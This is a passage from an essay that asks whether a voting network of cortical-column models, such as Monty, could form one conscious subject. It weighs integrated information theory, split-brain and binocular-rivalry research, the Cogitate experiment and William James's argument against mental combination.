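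Next, suppose A and B are at 1 and C is at 0. The majority still takes all three to 1, and cutting C's output still loses no information, so the three are reducible here too. But if we take A and B as a pair and hold C at 0, each stays at 1 only if the other is at 1. If coin flips replace the link from B to A, then A has one certain vote for 1, one certain vote against, and one random vote. The probability that both units will be at 1 falls from 1 to ½, which is a loss of 1 bit. Replacing the link from A to B causes the same loss. So A and B are integrated as a pair that excludes C.

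Real votes are rarely so rigid. The units in most of the published examples are noisy, and each unit's probability of switching on rises smoothly with the strength of its input. With the same setting, a unit in the toy case would follow a unanimous vote about 98% of the time and a two-to-one majority about 79% of the time. The table shows the loss from each cut, in bits.

| State of A, B, C | Units assessed | Cut | Strict majority | Graded votes |
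|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | All three | C's output | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, 1 | A and B | Link from B to A | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1, 0 | All three | C's output | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | A and B | Link from B to A | 1 | 0.41 |

With graded votes, a third vote for 1 is no longer redundant, because it makes the other units more reliable. When all three units agree, they are irreducible on the effect side, though to be a complex they would also need more integrated information than every smaller set. When C dissents, removing its vote makes the expected outcome more likely, which is not a loss under the theory. Random errors alone would not remove the redundancy, because if each unit followed any majority 90% of the time, whatever its size, C's vote would still make no difference when A and B agreed.

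Graded votes help less in a large network. With a hundred units under the same rule, all in state 1, cutting one unit's output would make a difference of only about 0.02 bits. The difference is small because each vote has little influence and the chance that all hundred units will be in their expected states is only about 16%.

A full calculation also needs the cause side. For the strict majority at 1, 1, 1, this can't change the result, because the smaller of the two values counts and the effect side is already zero. For the state 1, 1, 0, the published method can't assign a cause within the network. All three units apply the same rule to the same votes, so they can only produce 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, and something outside the network, such as a sensor, must have put it into the state 1, 1, 0.

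Real columns have thousands of cells and different inputs, so they are much less redundant than these units. But the example suggests that reaching a consensus doesn't by itself make the columns one subject. Voting is useful partly because the answer doesn't depend on any one column, while the theory counts a set of units as one system to the extent that its next state depends on the links between all its parts.

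### Monty is a program, and the theory assesses hardware

The columns discussed so far have been physical. In Monty they are software modules, and a vote is a number that a processor reads from memory and adds to another number. Integrated information theory applies to the transistors and their effects on one another, not to the modules that the program describes.

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They suspect that an ordinary computer would break up into many tiny complexes because its circuits have few inputs and outputs, and that these complexes would exist at the very short timescale of the computer's clock.

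Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They designed a basic computer from simple on-off units and had it simulate other systems exactly. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) describes one such pair. The original system has four logic gates and forms a single complex. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates and, as a whole, a φ of zero. Only small fragments of the computer count as complexes, and their structure is unrelated to that of the four gates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result holds whatever the computer simulates.

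If they are right, Monty on an ordinary computer is not one subject, however well its modules vote. Going from one module to eight adds data and calculations but no physical links. Switching off the votes slows recognition, but any change in which parts of the hardware are complexes would not correspond to the modules. Running each module on its own computer would add cables between them, but each computer would presumably still break up into fragments, and the cables would be obvious places to partition the system.

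Behaviour can't reveal whether IIT would count a system as one or several. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three electronic counters that each switch on an output after eight coins. Each has three units and goes through an equivalent cycle of eight states, but the units are connected differently. The first two counters are each a single complex, with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64, while the third splits into three.

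According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers asks why a conventional computer should lack consciousness if the theory searches every subsystem and every level of description for the highest value of integrated information. One answer is that the theory does find complexes in computers, but only small ones. However, the evidence for this comes from a machine with 117 gates, and Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has investigated how to search all levels of description in a real system. For a modern processor, the conclusion is an extrapolation from small circuits, though the reasons for it are plausible.

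A deeper disagreement is about whether the substrate should matter at all. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it performs the right functions, whatever it is made of. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) challenges integrated information theory with variations on a familiar thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person keeps talking about their experiences as before. If the new parts have the wrong causal structure, Tononi's theory implies that those reports become false at some point, though neither the person nor anyone else notices. A defender can reply that parts with the same physical connections as the neurons would preserve consciousness, and that only a replacement such as a central computer would end it. But this reply still accepts that the person's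 reports could become false without anyone noticing. Shanahan does not aim to reject the theory outright or to defend functionalism.

### What neuromorphic hardware would change

The theory does not restrict consciousness to living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as people are. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel reads the theory as potentially more open to machine consciousness than its rivals, because engineers could build hardware with as much integrated information as they liked.

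Neuromorphic chips implement neurons and their connections as physical circuits. On such a chip, a vote could be a signal sent directly from one column's circuit to another's, so the arguments about columns in the brain would apply to the chip too. If engineers wired each column densely but joined the columns with only a few wires, the chip would probably contain many small complexes. A lattice of overlapping links between neighbouring columns would be more likely to form a single complex.

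A chip described as "neuromorphic" may or may not count as one system under the theory. Some of these chips are digital inside and send their signals as packets through shared routers. The network diagram may show thousands of links between columns, but the signals physically travel over the same wires at different times. By the theory's standards, such a chip could be closer to an ordinary computer than to a brain. Two chips could therefore run the same column system and give the same answers, but only one might be a single subject.

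### Grids with a high Φ

The lattice is the best reason to expect unity in a network of columns, and also the source of the best-known objection to the theory. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple circuits, if large enough, would have more integrated information than a human brain. His examples include an error-correcting circuit and a flat grid of identical logic gates. He thinks the theory must be wrong if it implies that such circuits are far more conscious than people.

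Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published with *Giulio Tononi and Me*. In the reply's title, Tononi advises Aaronson to stare at a blank wall and reconsider, and refers to "the conscious grid". He accepts that the grid would be conscious. Haun and Tononi argue that even the sight of a blank wall has a great deal of structure, because it contains many spots and the relations between them. So a grid might have an experience of nothing but empty space.

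Barrett and colleagues offer a more conciliatory reply, arguing that a high Φ at one moment shouldn't be equated with a large amount of consciousness overall. They would also measure how much the contents of consciousness vary over time and how complex their structure is. A grid of inactive gates would have a high Φ but no variation and very little complexity. They describe what the grid would have as a minimal experience of an empty space, without even a sense of time.

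This makes the conclusion less absurd, but the reply works best for an inactive grid. A grid that is processing data keeps changing state, so it would have some variation too. Barrett and colleagues concede that even minimal consciousness in a grid may seem counterintuitive.

The same problem applies to a chip with columns arranged in a lattice. It would apparently have some experience of space before it had learned any objects, and while its sensors were covered. Anyone who finds that incredible also has reason to be wary of using the lattice as evidence that the columns in a brain form one subject.

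### Why nobody can calculate the answer

No one can settle the question by calculating φ for a real network of columns. The output layer of one column in the 2017 model has 4,096 cells, which form about 10¹²³³ different sets to compare, and each set can be cut in many ways. The published examples have only a handful of units because full calculations are not feasible for much larger systems.

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate Φ without calculating it exactly. *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation*, from November 2025, uses machine learning to do this and to find the main complex. Such estimates could help with networks slightly too large for an exact calculation. They would be hard to check on anything the size of a column, because there is no exact answer to compare them with.

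Albantakis defends toy models by arguing that their lessons carry over to larger systems. If modular networks of six units split into smaller systems and lattices don't, that is a reason to expect the same of larger versions. The arguments above about columns all depend on this step. It seems reasonable for extreme designs, but a network of columns has both strong modules and long-range links, so small examples can't show whether the modules would split it or the links would keep it one system.

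Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, arguing that φ and Φ are not well defined for real physical systems. Calculating them requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. At many levels of description, the next state also depends on earlier states, and the theory then gives no unique answer.

This affects the suggestion that each column could be one unit of a larger complex. Suppose a researcher describes each of Monty's modules only by the object it ranks as most likely, as if the modules were physical units. Two modules may both rank the mug highest, one after thirty observations and the other after two. The next observation might change the second module's top-ranked object but not the first's. The label "mug" leaves out the accumulated evidence, so it isn't enough to predict what happens next. Adding the evidence to the description would fix this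 case, but the theory requires comparing every level of description, including those that leave it out.

The method would also be hard to apply to analogue neuromorphic chips, whose voltages vary continuously. It treats all possible states as equally likely, and Barrett and colleagues note that this has no clear meaning for a continuous quantity without strict limits.

They also object when researchers say that measurements of brain activity approximate Φ. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate how much their predictions will differ. By contrast, economic output is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two. They consider every measure that researchers have applied to brains so far to be a proxy for Φ in this weaker sense. The same would be true of any number that engineers obtained by recording the traffic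 between a column system's modules.

### Could any experiment decide?

Some critics think these problems make the theory unscientific. IIT-Concerned (the collective name of a group of researchers), Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argue in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) report that more than 100 academics backed the charge of pseudoscience. Their paper, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assesses the charge critically and looks for lessons the field could draw from the dispute.

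Albantakis discusses a precise version of this charge, called the unfolding argument. Any network with loops has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In a column system, the loops are the votes that columns send back and forth. If the columns usually settle after ten rounds, engineers could instead build ten copies of every column and send the votes from each set of copies only to the next. The new machine would recognise the same cups and print the same words, but its φ would be zero because nothing in it feeds back. No test of its behaviour could show that consciousness had gone, so critics conclude that behaviour can't be evidence for the theory.

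Albantakis replies that healthy adults can also compare the theory's predictions with their own experience, which supports their reports in a way that the unfolded machine's reports would not be supported. Researchers could then establish the theory's credibility using evidence from people before applying it to machines.

That is a fair answer for human brains, where experiments can test whether changes in the cortex alter experience as the theory predicts. It helps less with column systems, since nobody can check from the inside whether a chip full of voting columns is one subject, thousands or none. Even if the theory's predictions held up in people, we would have to accept that causal structure, not function, explained that success before accepting its conclusion about the chip.

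## What do split brains and rival images show about unity without a hub?

People can describe their experiences, so evidence from them may settle questions that tests on a chip can't. None of this evidence directly tests voting between columns. But some brain surgeries resemble removing many of a column system's voting links at once, and some visual illusions show parts of the visual system reaching agreement or failing to.

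### When surgeons cut the link between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum joins the left and right halves of the cortex. It has about 200 million fibres, many of which connect matching regions on the two sides, so it resembles a set of lateral connections more than a hub. In rare cases of severe epilepsy, surgeons cut it to reduce the seizures.

After the operation, testers can send information to one hemisphere at a time. Anything to the left of where a person is looking reaches the right hemisphere first, and vice versa. Each hemisphere mainly feels and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. When "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient says "dog" and never reports a hot dog, while the left hand draws a fire.

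The neuroscientist Roger Sperry and colleagues had found similar divisions in animals. *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (Sperry, 1977) describes an experiment in which polarising filters showed a monkey's two hemispheres different shapes on the same panels. Food seemed to one hemisphere to follow whenever the monkey chose a circle over a cross, while the other saw the same choices as choices of the cross. Each hemisphere learned its own rule. In human patients, the right hemisphere sometimes produced a frown or a shake of the head when the left gave a wrong answer aloud. Sperry concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium".

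This is hard to check because the right hemisphere lacks speech. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A divided mind*, therefore gave special weight to patient P.S., who had extensive language skills in both hemispheres. They considered P.S. the first split-brain patient who clearly had two sets of conscious processes.

Sperry was struck by how complete each hemisphere seemed, and explained this by the brain having most of its basic machinery on both sides. The Thousand Brains Theory would also lead us to expect this completeness, since it places models of whole objects throughout the cortex. But two separate hierarchies, one in each hemisphere, would also survive cutting the connection between them, so this doesn't favour the theory over its rivals.

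### Two minds, or one with divided perception?

The psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely, which scans confirmed. As expected, the patients couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could report whether a single stimulus was present anywhere in view, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

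According to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017), both theories discussed so far imply that a brain stops producing a single conscious agent once the cortical connections between its parts break down. If Pinto and colleagues are right, unity needs less communication than either theory requires.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) reply in *Unifying control over the body* that two perceivers could produce the same results by coordinating. One hemisphere can signal to the other through tiny eye or face movements, a process they call cross-cueing. They cite an earlier patient, L.B., who could name numbers from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto and colleagues didn't publish response times for their spoken tests, which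 might have revealed a similar strategy. Crude location information could also cross through structures below the cortex, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side.

Their best evidence for two separate streams comes from a task in which patients do better than other people. When researchers divided a search display between the left and right visual fields, split-brain patients found the target about twice as fast as when the whole display was on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum gained nothing from this. The result is good evidence that the hemispheres can search independently, but unconscious processes can also run in parallel.

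*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a joint review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, who agreed that the evidence couldn't settle it. Patients can judge whether two lines on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended, and can see movement between two dots shown one after the other on each side. But most can't compare shapes or objects across the middle. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to choose silently among four options, each with its own mental image, then using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere. If the two choices were unrelated, they would match only about a quarter of the time, which would be strong evidence for two agents. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, have since defended the view that automatic processes are split but conscious ones are not.

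Cross-cueing has a close counterpart in Monty. Suppose an engineer deletes every vote between two groups of modules but leaves them sharing a motor system. If one group moves a shared sensor mount to the handle of a mug, the other group's input changes too. The groups can still influence each other by moving the sensors, so coordinated behaviour would be weak evidence that the votes had made them one system.

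### What a centimetre of fibres can do

Surgeons don't always cut the whole corpus callosum. In 2025, Santander, Bekir and colleagues published brain scans of a new group of adult patients in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. According to *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025), four of the six patients had a complete cut and two had a partial one, and the researchers compared them with 100 healthy adults. One patient with a partial cut, BT, had lost about 90% of the corpus callosum, leaving only a centimetre of fibres at the very back.

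The researchers scanned everyone at rest and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. In the patients with a complete cut, coordination between the hemispheres was mostly gone. In both patients with a partial cut, it looked almost normal, even in networks for attention and higher-order thought that BT's remaining fibres were not supposed to connect.

Bekir and colleagues compared BT's behaviour with that of three patients with complete cuts. BT passed every test. The researchers had expected BT to pass only the visual ones, because the surviving fibres belong to the splenium, a part of the corpus callosum that anatomists associate mainly with vision.

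| Test that requires both hemispheres | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the tester touched the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Patient TJ located 26 of 26 touches correctly when the same hand felt and answered, so TJ's poor score across hands was not due to a loss of feeling. TJ nevertheless said there was nothing in the left hand when it held an object, and the testers stopped after one trial. All three patients with complete cuts failed when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere, so Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responding that Pinto and colleagues had reported.

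One weakness of the comparison is that BT had almost six years to recover before the first tests, while the others had between six months and just under three years. But earlier patients with complete cuts have remained divided for much longer than that, so time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It may also be that BT never lost the connection between the hemispheres. Nobody tested BT soon after surgery, so Bekir and colleagues can't tell whether BT's brain reorganised itself. They think it probably did, because other patients with only the splenium left have shown some disconnection in the first months.

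The finding has a precedent in animals. Sperry mentioned in 1977 that they could combine visual information across the hemispheres if a one-centimetre strand at the back survived, and he estimated that such a strand has several hundred thousand fibres. BT's case extends this to people, and to touch and speech as well as vision.

All of the patients had intact connections below the cortex, yet only BT could reliably pass information about touches and objects from one side to the other. So a hub deep in the brain, if there is one, was not enough without some fibres between the two halves of the cortex. This favours connections between equals, but it doesn't rule out a hub within the cortex that spans both hemispheres.

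### Thinning the votes in a column system

For column systems, BT's case suggests that agreement may survive the loss of most long-range links, as long as some path remains. For example, eight Monty modules that all vote with one another have 56 one-way links. If they are divided into two groups of four, 24 links are inside the groups and 32 run between them. Cutting 30 of those 32 could still leave one module in each group able to exchange votes with the other side.

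Information from one group can still reach every module in the other, but it takes up to three rounds of voting instead of one. It goes first to the module at the bridge, then across to the second group, and then to the rest of that group. This works because a Monty module adds the votes it receives to its own scores, and its later votes reflect the total. But support can also return to the module it came from and be counted twice.

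The neurons of the 2017 model are worse at relaying because lateral input can't activate a cell that has no driving input. A column at the bridge can pass on support for a mug only if its own finger has felt something that fits a mug, so a thin bridge would limit which objects the two sides could agree on. BT's remnant seems to have no such limit, at least on these tests. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the remnant may carry abstract information about concepts instead of raw sensations, which would make it more like voting than a simple extension of each sense.

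Global workspace theory and integrated information theory both imply that a complete cut between the hemispheres divides consciousness. De Haan and colleagues point out that each hemisphere has its own prefrontal areas and could therefore support its own workspace. On this view, cutting a column system in half would leave two workspaces only if each half already had one. Integrated information theory predicts that as the links become fewer, one complex will abruptly become two at some threshold.

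BT's high scores don't show which side of that threshold his brain is on, because two complexes could still exchange information and pass the tests together. Bekir and colleagues describe a threshold in behaviour, and suggest that a patient called JKN, who had a few disconnections, may have had a smaller remnant than BT. But a relay network would also have such a threshold, since having one surviving path is very different from having none.

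The psychologist Michael Miller, one of the researchers, says the results could be direct evidence that unified consciousness requires only the back of the brain to be connected (Fernandez 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). This would fit integrated information theory, which places the main complex there. But Miller's suggestion goes further than the data, because BT's frontal networks were also coordinated and the study had no patient with only the front fibres left. Miller himself asks what would happen in that case.

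De Haan and colleagues say that a third view, recurrent processing theory, does not require integration for a unified mind. Their example is people tracking moving objects on both sides of a screen. Each hemisphere follows the objects on its own side independently, but the person seems to experience all of them together. If that is right, even two groups of columns that never vote with each other could contribute to one experience. The example is less convincing, though, because the person's hemispheres are still connected during the task.

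### Coordination without communication

Scans that show activity in two regions rising and falling together can be misleading. Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024), in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, found that some networks stay coordinated across the hemispheres after split-brain surgery, probably through routes below the cortex. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, added outside stimulation as another explanation. They scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched 15 minutes of film. The film increased coordination between the hemispheres, and not only in sensory and motor networks.

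Both hemispheres were responding to the same film, so their responses could have changed together without any exchange between them. Similarly, if eight modules in a column system sense the same mug, their scores for "mug" will rise together even with voting switched off. To show that voting unites the modules, an engineer would have to compare results with voting on and off, or give different modules different objects.

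### When the two eyes disagree

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image. Most people see one image and then the other rather than a blend, switching every few seconds although nothing in front of them changes. If perception is a consensus among parts of the visual system, rivalry occurs when two groups of those parts receive equally good evidence for incompatible answers.

Ilona Kovács and colleagues showed in 1996 that the groups need not correspond to the eyes. As *On the Art of Binocular Rivalry* describes it, they cut up a picture of a monkey's face and a picture of text on a jungle scene, then mixed the pieces so that each eye saw a patchwork of both. Most people saw the whole face at some times and the whole text at others. If rivalry were only a contest between the eyes, they should have seen one patchwork and then the other. Their visual systems had put together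 matching pieces from different eyes, which *Interocular Grouping in Perceptual Rivalry Localized with fMRI* calls interocular grouping.

This resembles voting about objects, because the pieces of the face seem to support one another wherever they come from. But Stuit, Paffen and colleagues (2014), in *Image-Based Grouping during Binocular Rivalry Is Dictated by Eye-Of-Origin*, used striped patterns and faces to separate the influence of the image from that of the eye, and concluded that grouping by image depends on which eye each part comes from. A face may therefore win partly because of simpler connections between cells that serve the same eye.

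The switch between images often starts in one place and spreads. In 2001, Hugh Wilson, Randolph Blake and Sang-Hun Lee showed each eye a different pattern around a large ring. When one pattern became visible at one point, it spread around the ring in a wave, replacing the other. The wave travelled about twice as fast when the pattern's lines ran along its path. Their model explains the wave without a central controller. Cells for each pattern inhibit nearby cells for the other. Once pattern A's cells win at one place, they silence B's cells there, which frees A's neighbouring cells from inhibition and lets them win too. In 2005, Lee, Blake and David Heeger found waves of activity in the primary visual cortex whose timing matched what people saw.

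These waves are good evidence that local interactions in the visual cortex can change a percept without a hub to control the change. They are weaker evidence for the Thousand Brains Theory, because striped patterns don't require models of objects, and the columns in the 2017 model reinforce each other by supporting the same object, not by removing inhibition in their neighbours. A column system would also need something like fatigue to switch percepts, or it would stay with the first consensus it reached.

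The spreading can also fail, and people often see a piecemeal mixture, with patches of one image next to patches of the other. *Cortical mechanisms for afterimage formation* cites a study in which such mixtures, along with blends of the two images, became more common the longer people watched. *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry* (Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues, 2025) objects that experiments usually reduce this experience to a few fixed categories, so the standard results may make rivalry look tidier than it is.

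The mixtures are a problem for the idea that consensus explains why experience is unified. The visual system has not settled on a face or on text, yet the person has a single experience of a patchwork. Voting may determine what someone sees at each place, but something else must explain why they see all the places together. Integrated information theory at least offers an explanation, since overlapping connections between neighbouring places could join the patches whatever each one showed.

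The losing image doesn't vanish from the brain either. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, recorded from face-responsive cells in monkeys and used eye movements to infer what the monkeys saw. Many of the cells followed the monkey's perception, but in single trials the researchers could decode both the image the monkey saw and the one it didn't. A Monty module behaves similarly when it keeps a weaker hypothesis in its list, so a column system could hold a suppressed alternative without a separate unconscious store.

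### Does the front of the brain cause the switch?

Global workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a leading part in conscious perception. Scans of people in binocular rivalry found activity there when their perception switched, but people usually pressed a button to report each switch, so some of the activity may have come from reporting. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes how Stefan Frässle and colleagues avoided this problem. They showed the two eyes patterns moving in opposite directions, and used the small reflex eye movements that follow motion to tell which pattern the person was seeing. Frontal activity was much weaker when people didn't have to report what they saw. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, discuss whether the remaining activity reflects awareness itself or the attention that people pay to their own experience.

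In 2015, Jan Brascamp, Randolph Blake and Tomas Knapen went further by making the switches almost impossible to notice. They gave the two eyes different inputs that looked so similar that people couldn't report when their perception had changed from one to the other, though other measurements showed that it had. The switches produced hardly any extra activity in frontal and parietal areas. This suggests that the visual system can select between two inputs by itself, and that much of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from noticing the change.

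Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, seem to have found the opposite. They recorded from groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during rivalry between images moving in opposite directions, and again used the monkeys' eyes to infer what they saw. They could tell from the cells' activity which direction a monkey was seeing, although the monkeys had not been trained to report it.

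The two results may be compatible. Brain scans measure the total activity of a great many cells. If one group of prefrontal cells stops firing for leftward motion as another starts firing for rightward motion, the total may hardly change, even though recordings from the cells would show the difference. The prefrontal cortex could then receive the outcome of a contest that visual areas had already settled. A workspace theorist could also argue that an unnoticeable switch never reached the workspace, so the theory would predict its absence from frontal areas.

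Timing doesn't settle which brain region starts the switch. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* reports recordings from patients with electrodes in their brains. Cells in the medial frontal lobe became active about two seconds before a reported change, but their activity didn't indicate which image the patient would see next. Cells in the medial temporal lobe that did distinguish the images became active about one second before the change. So a frontal region may help to unsettle the current percept without choosing the next one. In a column system, the equivalent would be a component that occasionally weakens every module's scores, after which the modules' votes determine a new winner.

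### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium, which included leading supporters of both theories, ran the largest direct comparison of the two. The supporters and neutral researchers agreed in advance on which results would count against each theory, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol*. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

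*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Functional MRI was used on 120 of them to show where brain activity occurs, and magnetoencephalography on 102 to track its timing from outside the head. The other 34 had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains. Everyone saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked out for a few target pictures, so the researchers could concentrate on the pictures people saw but didn't need to respond to.

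The theories disagreed about three things.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Mainly at the back of the brain. Supported | In the prefrontal cortex too. Supported for category, but not for identity and hardly for orientation |
| How does it last? | Activity at the back continues as long as the picture. Supported for some contents, but not for orientation | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. No second ignition |
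| Which areas interact? | Early and later visual areas stay synchronised. The synchrony was only brief | Visual areas link briefly with the prefrontal cortex. Not found with the agreed measure, but found with another |

Using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, the researchers could tell a face from an object more than 95% of the time, compared with about 70% using prefrontal recordings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They could also use the recordings from the back of the brain to tell which way a face was pointing, but they couldn't do this with the prefrontal recordings. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of a picture. A looser search found one, but its responses came earlier than the theory predicted.

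Integrated information theory did better on duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded a response for as long as the picture was visible. The missing synchrony was its most serious failure, because the theory holds that connections within the network specify the experience, so interactions across those connections should last as long as the experience does.

Supporters of both theories published their own interpretations alongside the results, but the consortium declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, from October 2026, argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements. Some defences are plausible. Only 12 electrodes in the synchrony analysis were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the analysis could have missed lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. That defence is weakened by the researchers'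 use of other methods to look for the synchrony. A workspace theorist could say that the end of an unimportant picture barely enters the workspace. But as Ferrante and colleagues point out, people clearly saw the screen go blank, and visual areas responded to the change. They also acknowledge that either side could revise its claims about the brain and keep the core of its theory, since the experiment tested neither the calculation of Φ nor the general idea of a broadcast.

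The results fit voting in one respect, because columns need to exchange votes only while they are settling on an answer, so brief interactions between visual areas would be enough. Hawkins's account of awareness, however, needs a stable pattern for as long as someone sees the object. The lasting responses at the back of the brain might be part of such a pattern, but each electrode picks up far too many cells to show whether individual columns agree.

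The next tests will use animals, in which researchers can record from single neurons more freely. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), again including supporters of both theories, set out a plan for monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Such recordings could come much closer to capturing the exchanges between columns that the Cogitate experiment couldn't detect.

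### Running the same tests on a column system

Engineers could repeat much of this work on Monty, with better control than anyone has over a brain. They could cut the voting links between two groups of modules one at a time and test each time whether one group can use what the other has sensed. The shared motor system would have to stay still to prevent cross-cueing. They could also give half the modules evidence for a mug and the other half evidence for a jug, in patches, to see whether all the modules settle on one object, stay divided, or switch back and forth.

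If a column system passed such tests with a few links, it would be reasonable, given the human cases, to say that it had some access unity without a hub. BT can name what the left hand feels even though most of the direct connections are gone, and waves of rivalry can cross the visual field without a central controller. The tests would still need to involve report or action, because agreement between modules isn't enough: two hemispheres can be synchronised in someone who can't name what is in their left hand.

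Extending the argument to experience is much harder. Everyone assumes that there is at least one conscious subject in a split-brain patient, and the dispute is about whether there are two. A column system might contain none. Cutting the voting connections between its columns might turn one set of answers into two, but that would not show that the system had any experience to divide.

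## Does agreement among many models make one subject?

Even if columns had whatever it takes to have experiences, it would be unclear how many subjects a system of columns contained. Integrated information theory settles this with its exclusion rule, but most other views have no such rule, so the best way to compare them is to apply them to particular cases.

In the *one-cup case*, a robot has a thousand columns, some for vision and some for touch, and all of them have settled on the same blue cup. In the *cup-and-kettle case*, five hundred columns sense a cup and have settled on "cup", while the other five hundred sense a kettle and have settled on "kettle". The two groups exchange no votes. But all the sensors are on one arm, and a single motor system moves it.

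### James's twelve men

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argues against the idea that a mind is a compound of smaller feelings. He imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

James bases this on the general claim that things combine only by acting on something other than themselves. Muscle fibres, for example, pull together because they share a tendon. Without it, they could contract just as hard but would achieve nothing jointly. If someone brought a hundred feelings together and a feeling of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, perhaps caused by the original hundred but not made up of them.

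Each of the twelve men has only one word, whereas every column has a model of the complete cup, so a closer comparison is a thousand people who each think the same whole sentence. James's argument gives no reason to believe in an additional thinker who thinks it on behalf of the group. If columns are subjects at all, his reasoning suggests that there are a thousand subjects in both the one-cup case and the cup-and-kettle case, because agreement changes what the columns think without changing how many there are.

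James quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who asked whether a blind man and a deaf man could together compare colours with sounds. Brentano thought they could not, even if they were conjoined twins. Columns with different contents, such as those that register blue and those that register warmth, are in the same position, even after they have all settled on "cup".

James considers a possible solution, that every brain cell has its own consciousness and ours belongs to one "pontifical" cell that all the others influence. He objects that anatomists have found no such cell. He adds that a cell is made of molecules, and molecules of atoms, so someone who reasons this way has no grounds for stopping at the cell.

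That second objection is a problem for anyone who uses James's example to argue that agreement among columns doesn't make one subject. A column is itself made of thousands of neurons. If a thousand columns can't be one subject because they are many, the neurons in a column can't be one subject either, so there aren't a thousand subjects. A critic therefore has to say what unites the neurons within a column but doesn't unite the columns. The density of the connections might be an answer, but then the question is about wiring, which James's example doesn't settle.

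James was also less sceptical than his example suggests. In a footnote he insists that a higher state can emerge when lower ones come together, and denies only that it is their sum. So his argument allows that in the one-cup case a single subject sees the cup. The voting would then help to cause that subject's experience, and any experiences the columns had would exist in addition to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) distinguishes two readings of the argument. On the first, when experiences fuse, a new experience replaces them, and they don't survive as its parts. On the second, separate subjects can't combine into a new subject. Someone who thinks that ordinary experiences have parts can answer the second by saying that one person had all the parts from the start, so no subjects had to combine. A supporter of column systems could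 say the same only by assuming that the system was already one subject before its columns voted.

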